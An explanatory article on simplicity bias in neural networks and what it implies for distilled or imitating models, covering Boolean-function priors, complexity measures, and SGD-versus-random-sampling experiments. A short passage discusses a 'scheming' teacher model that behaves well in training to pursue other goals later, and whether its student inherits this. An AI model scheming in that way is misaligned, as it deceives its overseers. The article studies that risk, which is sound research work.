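# Simplicity bias in neural networks and what it implies for trained imitators

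## Many functions fit the same data

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, or of the method that trains it, to favour functions with short descriptions. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs match a set of examples. Many networks have far more weights than training examples, so a great many settings of the weights would match the examples equally well. These settings can compute very different functions, and the function the network ends up with determines what it does with every input outside the examples.

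Researchers began studying simplicity bias to explain why neural networks generalize, that is, why they do well on new inputs. The bias also matters for imitation, because developers often train a model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger model, a person, or a person working with software. Several rules may reproduce that behaviour on the training examples. If networks favour the simplest one, the imitator may learn a different rule from the one the original uses, and some people who work on AI safety worry that it could then have different aims.

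Suppose a device has three switches and a lamp. Each switch is written as 0 for off or 1 for on, so 011 means the first switch is off and the other two are on. We have tried six of the eight settings. The lamp was off at 000, 001 and 010, and on at 101, 110 and 111. The lamp might copy the first switch, or it might follow the majority of the switches. Both rules fit all six records, but they give opposite results for the two untried settings, 011 and 100.

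| Rule that fits all six records | Lamp at 011 | Lamp at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first switch | off | on |
| Follow the majority | on | off |
| First switch on, and at least one other | off | off |
| First switch on, or both of the others | on | on |

The table is complete because two open settings with two possible outcomes each leave exactly four functions. All four fit the records equally well, so a person who bets on the first row is relying on something besides the data. In machine learning, this is called an inductive bias.

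Seven switches have 128 settings and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained small networks on 64 of the 128 settings, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions (about 2 × 10¹⁹) that fit perfectly. They compared the networks with an unbiased learner, which picked at random among the functions that fit and did no better than chance on the other 64 settings. Even a cleverer algorithm would need a bias, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target function. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues more generally that any learning method carries restrictive assumptions, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

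### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines the relation between a network's weights and its behaviour before any training, to find where the network's bias comes from. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the input-output function f that the network computes with those weights.

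A single artificial neuron, for example, multiplies each switch's value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and turns the lamp on if the total is above zero. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 with a constant of −1.5 give the majority rule. Weights of 2, 0 and 0 with a constant of −1 copy the first switch. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 give the last row of the table if the constant is −1.5 and the third row if it is −2.5. In each case, doubling all the numbers or changing them slightly doesn't affect what the lamp does. So each function has a region of weight settings that produce it, and these regions can differ in size.

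The prior over functions, P(f), measures how large they are. It is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1{θ computes f} p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution the random weights are drawn from, usually a bell curve for each weight. The term in braces is 1 when the weights compute f and 0 otherwise, so the integral is the total probability of all weight settings that compute f. For a small network, one can estimate this probability by drawing the weights many millions of times and finding the fraction of draws that compute f.

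Now bring in a training set S, and keep only the fitting solutions, the functions that make no error on it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over functions:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S)

Because the rule for keeping a function is all or nothing, P(S | f) is 1 for a function that fits and 0 for one that does not. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all the fitting functions, or in other words the chance that random weights happen to fit the data. It is the same number for every candidate. For any two fitting functions f and g, therefore,

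P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g)

Suppose a network with random weights copies the first switch in 3% of draws, follows the majority in 1%, and implements each of the other two rules in the table in 0.5%. Every other function gets at least one of the six records wrong, so only these four rules remain. Together they make up 5% of draws, and dividing each rule's share by that total gives probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Copying the first switch is still three times as likely as following the majority, as it was before the data arrived. The records rule out functions that don't fit them, but the relative odds of the remaining rules come entirely from the prior.

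That result depends on requiring a perfect fit. If the labels contained noise, or if the trainer tolerated some errors, functions that fit better would become more probable relative to those that fit worse. The result also assumes that weights are drawn at random until they fit the data, which hardly anyone does because it would take far too long for a network of useful size. Practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small weight changes that each reduce the error. Experiments have to determine how closely its results follow this posterior.

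### Putting a number on simplicity

The usual theoretical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A function on a finite list of inputs can be written as a string by listing its outputs in a fixed order. With the eight settings in numerical order, "copy the first switch" is 00001111 and "follow the majority" is 00010111. A function of seven switches is a string of 128 digits. A very short program can print 01 repeated 64 times, but a program that prints the results of 128 coin tosses will almost certainly have to contain the string itself.

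Most strings resemble the coin tosses, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit the data will nearly always pick a complicated one.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search for the first string with a complexity above a billion bits, and print that string. But the second program would then describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

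The measure also depends on the programming language. Programs can be translated from one language to another by adding an interpreter of fixed length, so complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant. The constant matters less as strings grow longer, but for a given string, Sterkenburg points out, the gap between two languages "can be literally anything". Anyone who claims that one rule is shorter than another therefore has to specify the language.

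Researchers therefore use a computable substitute in experiments, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from the family of algorithms behind common file compression. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", copying earlier stretches where it can and starting a new word when copying fails. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the words reading in each direction, take the average, and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 digits. A string of 128 identical digits gets the minimum score of 7 by definition. The alternating string 0101… needs three words (a 0, a 1, and one long copy of what came before) and scores 21. Entropy is a cruder measure that depends only on the proportions of zeros and ones, so it gives the alternating string its maximum score.

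Lempel-Ziv complexity detects little besides repetition. The binary digits of π score about as high as coin tosses, even though a short program can generate them. The score can also change with the order in which the inputs are listed, although Valle Pérez and colleagues judge the effect negligible for a plain numerical order. They repeated their measurements with other complexity measures, including the size of the smallest logical expression for a function, and the results broadly agreed that the functions random networks frequently produce have low complexity. This is consistent with a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived for a much wider class of systems in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They showed that the maximum probability of an output falls exponentially as its complexity rises. Because this is only an upper bound, it does not prove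 that a given network is biased, so the bias has to be measured.

### Training one system to imitate another

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes the simplest form.

 The teacher gives each possible label a score, z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" τ above 1 evens the probabilities out, so that the less likely labels carry more weight. The student then adjusts its own scores to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

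loss = −τ² Σⱼ softmaxⱼ(z_teacher / τ) · log softmaxⱼ(z_student / τ)

A teacher model that gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat and an 8% chance of showing a fox provides more information than the label "cat", so fewer functions match its probabilities than match the labels alone. But matching those probabilities constrains the student only on the inputs in the distillation data.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish how well a student predicts the right answers on new inputs (generalization) from how well it matches its teacher's predictions (fidelity). One of their measures of fidelity is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher rank the same label first. High agreement can mislead, because two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of the inputs even if they are unrelated. Stanton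 and colleagues therefore also train a second student on a different teacher, and check whether the first student agrees with the first teacher more than the second student does.

Iterated amplification trains a model by repeated imitation. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge alone. A person splits a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model assist the person in the next round. In the experiments, a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person, and on five algorithmic tasks the model learned almost as quickly as it did from the true answers. An imitator's aims matter here because it becomes part of the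 system that its successor imitates. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds that the model has to compress what the person and the assistants do for the method to be practical. During that compression, a shorter rule could replace the original one.

A faithful copy is an imitator that follows the same rule as the system it imitates, so it also agrees with that system on inputs outside the training data. A stand-in follows a different rule that matches the system on the training data but not elsewhere. If the lamp follows the majority, a network that copies the first switch is a stand-in, because it is right about all six records but wrong about both untried settings. Stanton and colleagues discuss the same possibility as a problem of "identifiability", meaning that the distillation data does not distinguish high-fidelity students from low-fidelity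 ones. They distinguish this from a failure of optimization, where the student does not match the teacher even on the training data. Such a student is neither a faithful copy nor a stand-in, and its errors are not evidence that it found a simpler rule that fits the data.

### What "different motives" can mean

The worry that an imitator might have different motives from the original can mean that it would behave differently on some input outside the training data. It can also mean that its internal computation differs, even where its behaviour is the same. For example, one program may multiply two numbers by looking up the answer in a table and another by repeated addition, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

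Hubinger compares a "myopic" imitator with a non-myopic one. The myopic imitator chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what the imitated system would say, while the non-myopic one chooses its output for the consequences. Both give the same answers for as long as the expected answer has the consequences the non-myopic imitator favours. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a teacher that is scheming, which means that it behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal later. The student might become a schemer itself, or it might only predict what a schemer would do. The predictor might not generalize like a real schemer in every case, which Redwood Research sees as an additional reason to hope that the scheming can be trained away.

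A different computation need not mean a different motive, though. Christiano and colleagues expect the model in iterated amplification to solve problems differently from how the person and assistants did. They count this as an advantage, since treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than breaking it into parts. If two computations gave the same output on every possible input, the model would behave the same way with either one. The dangerous case is when two computations give the same outputs throughout training but different ones afterwards.

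The prior P(f) gives only limited help with that case because of how the experiments define a function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines it by the labels a network gives to the training inputs and a fixed list of test inputs, and describes this as a coarse-graining of the function on the full range of inputs. With seven switches, the list can contain all 128 settings, and P(f) then covers everything the network could do, but no list can contain every possible photograph. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a sample of 1,000. Two networks that label those 1,000 images alike count as the same function, even if they would label other images differently.

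Knowing a network's output for every possible input does not tell us how the network computes it. P(f) adds together all the weight settings that give the same outputs, including any that compute them differently. In principle, one could split this total into a separate probability for each computation, but that would require a test for whether two networks run the same computation, and counting outputs does not provide one. Similarly, a low Kolmogorov complexity for f means that some short program computes f, but a network with the same outputs may be running a much longer one.

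## Seven-bit Boolean functions: what random networks compute

Boolean functions, like those of the lamp and switches, have inputs and outputs that are all 0 or 1. With seven switches, researchers can estimate the prior over functions directly by counting how often random weights produce each function.

### Counting the functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues made this count for a network with seven inputs, two layers of 40 neurons each, and one output. The neurons were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The researchers drew the weights between 10 million and 10 billion times, from bell curves and from flat distributions of several widths, and recorded the resulting function each time.

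If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and even 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the choice of weight distribution made very little difference. When the researchers ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed a simple formula:

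P(r) = 1 / (128 · ln 2 · r)

This is a form of Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in a text. Since 128 · ln 2 is about 89, the most frequent function should appear in about 1.1% of draws, the second in half as many, and the millionth about once in 90 million draws. The formula has no adjustable constants, so the close fit is more impressive. If it holds down to the last function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

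Sampling can't reliably measure the probabilities of very rare functions. In a sample of 100 million draws, a function that appears once gets an estimated probability of 10⁻⁸, even if its true probability is a billion times smaller. Valle Pérez and colleagues left functions that appeared only once out of their plots of probability against complexity. All the frequent functions that remained had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

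### Why a frequent function has to be simple

The bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived in 2018 predicts this pattern. For a function f it has the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a computable estimate of the complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f.

The idea comes from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in 1974 for programs made of random bits. A given program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so an output whose shortest program has K bits appears with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ. Levin showed that this probability exceeds 2⁻ᴷ by at most a constant factor.

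A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, but the upper half of the theorem carries over to it. Suppose a program contains a description of the network. It can then try out the possible weight settings, rounded to some precision, and work out how often each function appears. It can also give every function a code word, with shorter words for more frequent functions. Under a standard coding scheme, a function with probability P(f) gets a word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. The description of the network and the code word together identify the function, so

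K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + (length of the network's description) + constant

A function that appears once in a thousand draws has a code word of about 10 bits, so it can be only about 10 bits more complex than the network's own description. The upper bound on P(f) therefore halves with each extra bit of K(f).

The bound is useful only if the network's description is short compared with those of the functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that it is, because the length of the instructions for setting the weights and running the network grows only logarithmically with the number of switches, n, while a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. But for seven switches, 2ⁿ is just 128 bits, or 16 characters of text, and hardly any programming language could describe a neural network in so little space. The argument guarantees nothing at this size, so the match between the bound and the counts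 is an empirical finding. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, add that the rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and that nobody fully understands why computable substitutes work so well.

A ceiling also allows simple functions that almost never appear. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give an example with five switches in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper. The pattern 1001 repeated eight times is easy to describe, but it never appeared in 100 million draws.

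Another example is parity, which turns the lamp on or off depending on whether the number of switches that are on is even or odd. A very short program can compute it, but flipping any single switch changes the result. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that, for a very wide random ReLU network and a typical input of n bits, the nearest input with a different output is on average at least √(n / (2π ln n)) flips away. With 1,000 bits that is almost five flips, compared with one for a function picked uniformly at random. Their simulations suggest that if bits flip in random order, a network's output changes after about a third of them have flipped, compared with two flips for the random function. The probability that a random network computes parity therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows, even though parity has a short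 program.

De Palma and colleagues treat this insensitivity as a kind of simplicity, and every function that has it also has low Kolmogorov complexity. But some functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, such as parity, lack it. So showing that one rule is shorter than another does not establish that a random network is more likely to compute the shorter one. Their theorem applies to long inputs, and the simulations match it from about 100 bits upwards, so it does not settle what random networks compute on seven-bit inputs.

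### One function against a whole level

A random network can be far more likely to compute a particular simple function than a particular complex one without computing simple functions most of the time, because there are so many more complex functions.

For a single neuron, the probabilities can be calculated exactly. Suppose it has two switches and no constant term, and its weights have sizes 2 and 1 with random signs. If both weights are positive, the lamp is on at three of the four settings. With +2 and −1 it is on at two settings, with −2 and +1 at one, and with both negative at none. The four sign patterns are equally likely, so each count from 0 to 3 has a probability of one quarter. In the same 2019 work, Mingard and colleagues proved that all possible counts are equally likely for any number of switches, as long as the distribution of the weights is symmetric. With seven switches,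 each count from 0 to 127 has a probability of 1/128.

Only one function never turns the lamp on, so it gets the whole 1/128 for a count of zero. Seven functions turn it on at exactly one setting, and they share the same amount, an average of 1/896 each. Many more functions have counts near the middle, so their average share is smaller still. The probability of a function therefore varies enormously, even though every count is equally likely. The theorem also proves that a bias exists, which the bound of Dingle and colleagues assumes. Mingard and colleagues showed that adding ReLU layers to very wide networks strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

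Zipf's law implies something similar for the larger network. Under the formula, the functions between any rank and twice that rank have a total probability of about 1/128. The functions ranked from 1,000 to 2,000 are therefore about as likely, taken together, as those ranked from one billion to two billion. There are 128 doublings from the first function to the last, so if the formula holds throughout, about half of all draws produce a function outside the 2⁶⁴ most probable.

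An ideal complexity measure would assign complexity K to about 2ᴷ functions. The total probability of each complexity level is the number of functions at that level times the probability of each function. The table compares these totals for three hypothetical learners, scaled so that the total at K = 20 is 1 for each.

| Complexity K | Number of functions | Total if all functions are equally likely | Total if P(f) ∝ 2^(−0.8K) | Total if P(f) ∝ 2^(−K) |
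|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10⁶ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 1 |
| 120 | 10³⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 | 1 |

In the last column, the number of functions grows with complexity exactly as fast as the probability of each one falls. The learner in the column before it still has a very strong simplicity bias. A function with complexity 20 is 10²⁴ times as probable as one with complexity 120. But the complex level has a million times as much total probability, so a random draw will almost always produce a complex function. Small changes in the exponent have large effects because the number of functions grows so fast.

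Researchers can measure the total probability of each complexity level, P(K), far more reliably than the probability of most individual functions. A function that appears only once in the sample provides a poor estimate of its own probability, but it still adds one draw to its level's count.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

Mingard and colleagues measured these totals in their 2025 paper and then changed them. Earlier studies had found a simplicity bias in networks that generalize well but could not adjust its strength, so some other property of the networks might have explained why they generalized. Mingard and colleagues solved this problem by switching to tanh neurons, which squeeze their totals into the range from −1 to 1.

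Their main network had 10 layers of 40 tanh neurons, large enough to compute all 2¹²⁸ functions. They drew its weights 100 million times from a bell curve and repeated this for several values of the curve's width, σw, from 1 to 8. A deep tanh network with large weights becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until even neighbouring settings of the switches have nearly unrelated outputs. They prove in the 2023 version of the paper that all functions are equally likely in the limit of infinite depth, layer width and weight size. ReLU networks do not become chaotic in this way, and changing σw barely affected them.

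At σw = 1, which gives nearly the same prior as a ReLU network, P(K) was almost flat. A random network of this kind is about as likely to compute a function from one level of complexity as from another. The last column of the table shows this cancellation. The standard network can learn a range of functions because no level starts with an overwhelming advantage.

At σw = 8, P(K) rose steeply with complexity, but the network was still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The average probability is 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and would almost certainly not appear in 100 million draws. Mingard and colleagues therefore extrapolated, extending the measured curve to lower complexities and dividing each level's probability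 by its estimated number of functions. In their smaller test with five switches, they could observe the simplest functions directly, and P(K) again grew exponentially.

P(K) is not very sensitive to the standard setting of σw = 1. In response to a referee, the researchers also tried smaller values, and P(K) stayed roughly flat. In a 10-layer network, it began to change noticeably only when σw reached about 1.5.

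### What 64 examples change

The next experiment tested whether the difference in the priors affects what networks learn. Mingard and colleagues chose target functions of varying complexity, trained each network on 64 of the 128 settings until it made no errors, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points, using a variant of SGD that more often selects the examples the network is getting wrong. Valle Pérez and colleagues had introduced the variant because ordinary SGD often failed to fit these functions.

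An unbiased learner got half of the test settings wrong whatever the target. The standard network did much better on simple targets, and its errors increased with the target's complexity. The network with σw = 8 did significantly worse than the standard one on the simpler targets, and both did badly on very complex ones. The two networks had the same architecture and training method, and both fitted the training data perfectly, so the σw = 8 network's weaker bias towards simplicity is the most natural explanation for the gap.

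The function that the σw = 8 network found most often was typically more complex than the target, while the standard network's most common function was typically simpler. If the target is seen as a system to imitate, the standard network's most common result was an imitation that followed a simpler rule. For simple targets, this imitation disagreed with the target on few of the other 64 settings.

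Bayes' rule explains how training data can pick out a narrow range of complexities from a flat prior. Suppose a function disagrees with the target on a fraction ε of all settings. If the m training examples are independent, it agrees with all of them with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong at a single setting out of 128 survives about 61% of the time. One that is wrong on 5% of settings survives about 4% of the time, and one that is wrong on a quarter survives about once in 100 million times. For a function unrelated to the target, which is wrong on about half, the chance is 5 × 10⁻²⁰. (The experiment never repeats an example, so the true chances are somewhat lower.)

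The standard network might compute a simple target once in a million draws. Unrelated functions may make up nearly all of the other draws, but only a fraction of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of them fit the 64 examples. After training, the target is therefore about 10¹³ times as probable as all the unrelated functions together. The main alternatives to the target are functions that differ from it at only a few settings.

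To predict the outcome for every level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior by the chance of survival:

P(K | S) ∝ P(K) · (1 − ε_K)ᵐ

They estimated ε_K by averaging the survival chances of the five functions at level K that came closest to the target. This survival term does not depend on the network. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak sharpens as m increases. Multiplying it by a flat prior leaves the peak roughly in place, while a prior that rises steeply with complexity shifts the result towards functions that are too complex.

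The predictions captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found, across both values of σw and different targets and training set sizes. Using only the best function at each level, or the best 50, changed little. This is good evidence that the prior still matters after training, at least in this small system. But the formula is a rough approximation that predicts only the relative weight of different levels, and the researchers justify it mainly on the grounds that it works. It also assumes that SGD finds functions roughly as often as random sampling would, an assumption that needs separate tests on larger networks.

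In a further experiment, the researchers set a maximum complexity and discarded every learned function above it. They used 100 training examples, which 2²⁸ functions (about 270 million) fit, few enough to check one by one for the unbiased learner. All the learners did best when the maximum equalled the complexity of the target. As the maximum rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew linearly. Standard learning theory predicts this, because its upper limit on the error is proportional to the logarithm of the number of available functions, and each extra bit of complexity doubles that number. The standard network's error hardly changed, since it rarely found the complex functions. In 10,000 samples it produced no solution with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, while the σw = 8 network produced none below about 70.

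### Objections and limits

According to the *Peer Review File*, the journal's referees disagreed about how much can be learned from a network with seven Boolean inputs. Referee 2 called the network "extremely unrealistic" and proposed a title restricted to 10-layer networks on seven Boolean variables. The researchers compared their approach to the Ising model, a simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it keeps the essential behaviour. That is a good reason to study a small system, but it does not show that large ones behave the same way.

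The additional experiments are stronger evidence, though they did not persuade Referee 2. Very wide networks gave similar results, so 40 neurons per layer is probably not the problem. Another experiment used 128 switches, which allow 2¹²⁸ inputs. An ordinary network generalized on simple functions but not on complex ones, and networks with slightly larger σw did not generalize at all. This test shows that the learning behaviour persists, but it does not measure the whole prior, because nobody can write out a function in full with so many inputs.

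Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR10. Errors on new images increased with σw and with the number of layers, as the Boolean results suggest. They measured complexity as the share of images that have a close neighbour with a different label, and random networks with larger σw produced more complex labellings. The system was too big for them to calculate how the prior and the data combine, so the image results are consistent with the Boolean explanation but don't test all of it.

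Referee 3 recommended publication but asked for statistical tests of the agreement between predicted and observed complexities, which the researchers added. Referee 4 asked whether the puzzle was still open, because infinitely wide networks are equivalent to kernel methods, an older class of learning methods whose errors theorists can calculate. Those calculations show that a method does well when its built-in preferences match the task. The researchers replied that this doesn't explain why the preferences match, and that their comparison with all the functions a network could have learned helps explain it. Referee 4 accepted the revised paper.

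Another weakness is that the exact flatness of P(K) depends partly on the complexity measure. Any function of seven switches can be written out in 128 bits, but Lempel-Ziv scores go up to about 179 because the measure stretches the top of the scale. When Mingard and colleagues used entropy and the size of the shortest logical formula instead, the curves differed in detail, but the σw = 8 network was still much closer to random strings than the standard network was. Entropy alone cannot account for the bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, which all have maximum entropy, and networks still made fewer errors on those with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

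A preference for simple functions also hurts generalization when the target is complex. On random targets, Valle Pérez and colleagues' network did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse, as the "no free lunch" theorems would suggest. Parity, unlike a random target, can be described by a short rule. With five switches and 16 training examples, the standard network still did worse than chance on parity, as one would expect if its prior is biased against that function. With seven switches and 100 of the 128 settings to learn from, it generalized well on both parity and the repeated 1001 pattern. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason.

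## Does training return what random sampling would return?

The posterior P(f | S) is the probability of getting the function f by drawing weights at random until they fit the data S. SGD could reach some solutions far more often than random sampling would, and the prior would then be a poor guide to which imitator training produces.

### Counting what SGD finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues estimated how often each method finds each function. For SGD, they trained the same network on the same data between 10,000 and a million times, with new random starting weights each time, and counted how often each function came out. They stopped most runs as soon as the network made no errors on the training data.

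The main experiment trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and learned from 10,000 images. Two trained networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

Estimating the posterior by drawing random weights until some happened to fit 10,000 images is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, the distribution of its outputs on any fixed list of images approaches a multidimensional bell curve. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for two images are correlated. Standard formulas give the distribution of outputs on the test images once the outputs on the training images are known. The researchers drew a million samples from this distribution and used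 the sign of each output as its label.

SGD and the Gaussian process put most of their probability on the same functions. For each method, a few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The 913 functions found by both accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. For the most frequent functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. By comparison, the average function has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

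The agreement also held for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, when they were trained on pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. It was weaker for a network that classified film reviews and for another that classified radar signals. Four variants of SGD gave similar results on MNIST, and the agreement became stronger as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because of the parameter-function map rather than a special property of SGD.

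Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by picturing each function as a basin in the space of weights. SGD starts at a random point and moves into a basin. If some basins are many orders of magnitude larger than others, most runs should end in the large ones, whatever the details of the path. They compare this with evolution, where the RNA shapes found in nature tend to be those that random sequences fold into most often, because an evolutionary search comes across the frequent shapes first.

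The details of training still had some effect. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% when each step used a batch of 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order because networks trained either way do far better than chance. That is reasonable for explaining why networks generalize at all, but a change that more than doubles the error rate could also decide which of two similar rules an imitator learns.

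### What the agreement depends on

The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks exactly but finite ones only approximately, so Mingard and colleagues used wide layers. They used only two-class tasks that were easy enough for the same function to come up repeatedly. Their test sets had to be small, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed.

The Gaussian process in the main experiment also applied a stricter condition than the posterior P(f | S). It treated the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1 and required outputs close to those values on the training images, while a fitting solution only needs outputs with the right sign. When Mingard and colleagues used a condition closer to this one, the two probabilities were still strongly correlated but matched less exactly, possibly because this calculation needs a further approximation. In those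 comparisons they calculated posterior probabilities only for functions the optimizer had already found, so they could have missed functions that random sampling would often return but training rarely finds.

The agreement became much weaker when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. Training still found nearly all the functions that were likely under random sampling, but most runs ended at other functions. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the posterior, which favours low-error functions less strongly when labels are noisy, so basin sizes differ less and other influences on the optimizer's path matter more. Something similar may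 happen when a model learns to reproduce a person's careless mistakes along with their correct answers.

### Guess and check

For a small enough training set, researchers can sample the posterior of a finite network directly by drawing random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. Chiang, Ni and colleagues called this "guess and check" in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to distinguish two classes of images from MNIST or CIFAR10. The training sets had at most 32 images, because the computation needed rises very quickly with each added image. A function picked uniformly at random would fit 32 two-class examples about once in four billion tries.

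The LeNet that Chiang and colleagues used had more than 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Even so, the guessed networks reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among weight settings with no training error, those that generalize well fill most of the space. SGD would then generalize well because it is likely to land in the largest region.

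Chiang and colleagues' comparison depended on how they grouped the networks. They compared guessed and trained networks with similar training losses, which are lower when a network gives its correct answers by a wider margin. In *Loss landscape is all you need*, a set of slides on the same work, Chiang, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping, because most guessed networks have higher losses. But the volume hypothesis is about all weight settings that fit the training data, and grouping by loss removes one of the main differences between SGD's solutions and typical ones.

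Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with how Chiang and colleagues initialized SGD. In the ReLU networks they consider, scaling up a layer's weights makes the outputs larger but leaves the labels the same, so the scale doesn't affect guess and check. It affects SGD a great deal, because SGD moves the weights less when the loss is already low. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights from between −1 and 1, which is large for such a network. As soon as the network classified the training images correctly, its large outputs made the loss tiny, and training practically stopped.

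Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNets for each method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. Guess and check reached an average test accuracy of 82.8%, and SGD with the large starting weights reached 83.6%. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%.

They then started SGD from weights that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Peleg and Hein conclude that the best-generalizing functions occupy only a small part of the space of fitting solutions. SGD reaches them by moving the boundary between the classes further away from the training images. Part of the disagreement with Mingard and colleagues could come from continued training, since Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes through the data. But even when they stopped after one pass, SGD was more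 accurate than guess and check at the same loss.

Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth to separate the effect of the architecture from that of SGD. Increasing width improved the results of SGD but left guess and check about the same, so Peleg and Hein credit SGD with the improvement. Increasing depth made guess and check worse and did not help SGD, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since their training sets were tiny. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* gives a counterexample in matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network that theorists often study, where guess and check provably generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

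### Why random guesses generalize at all

An accuracy of 82.8% after 16 images is still far above chance, and it comes from a method that doesn't favor any of the weight settings that fit the data over the others. Berchenko's *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* (2024) and *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), by Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, explain how this can happen. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarizes the argument common to both papers.

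Let p be the probability that a single random draw computes the target function. The target always fits the data, so guess and check stops after at most 1/p draws on average. As in the Boolean experiments, a function with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The chance that such a function turns up and fits before the search ends is therefore at most about

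(1 − ε)ⁿ / p

If the target comes up once in a million random draws of the weights, then with 175 examples the chance of ending with an error rate above 10% is less than 1%. The formula does not include the number of weights, so a huge network can generalize from few examples as long as random weights compute the target often enough.

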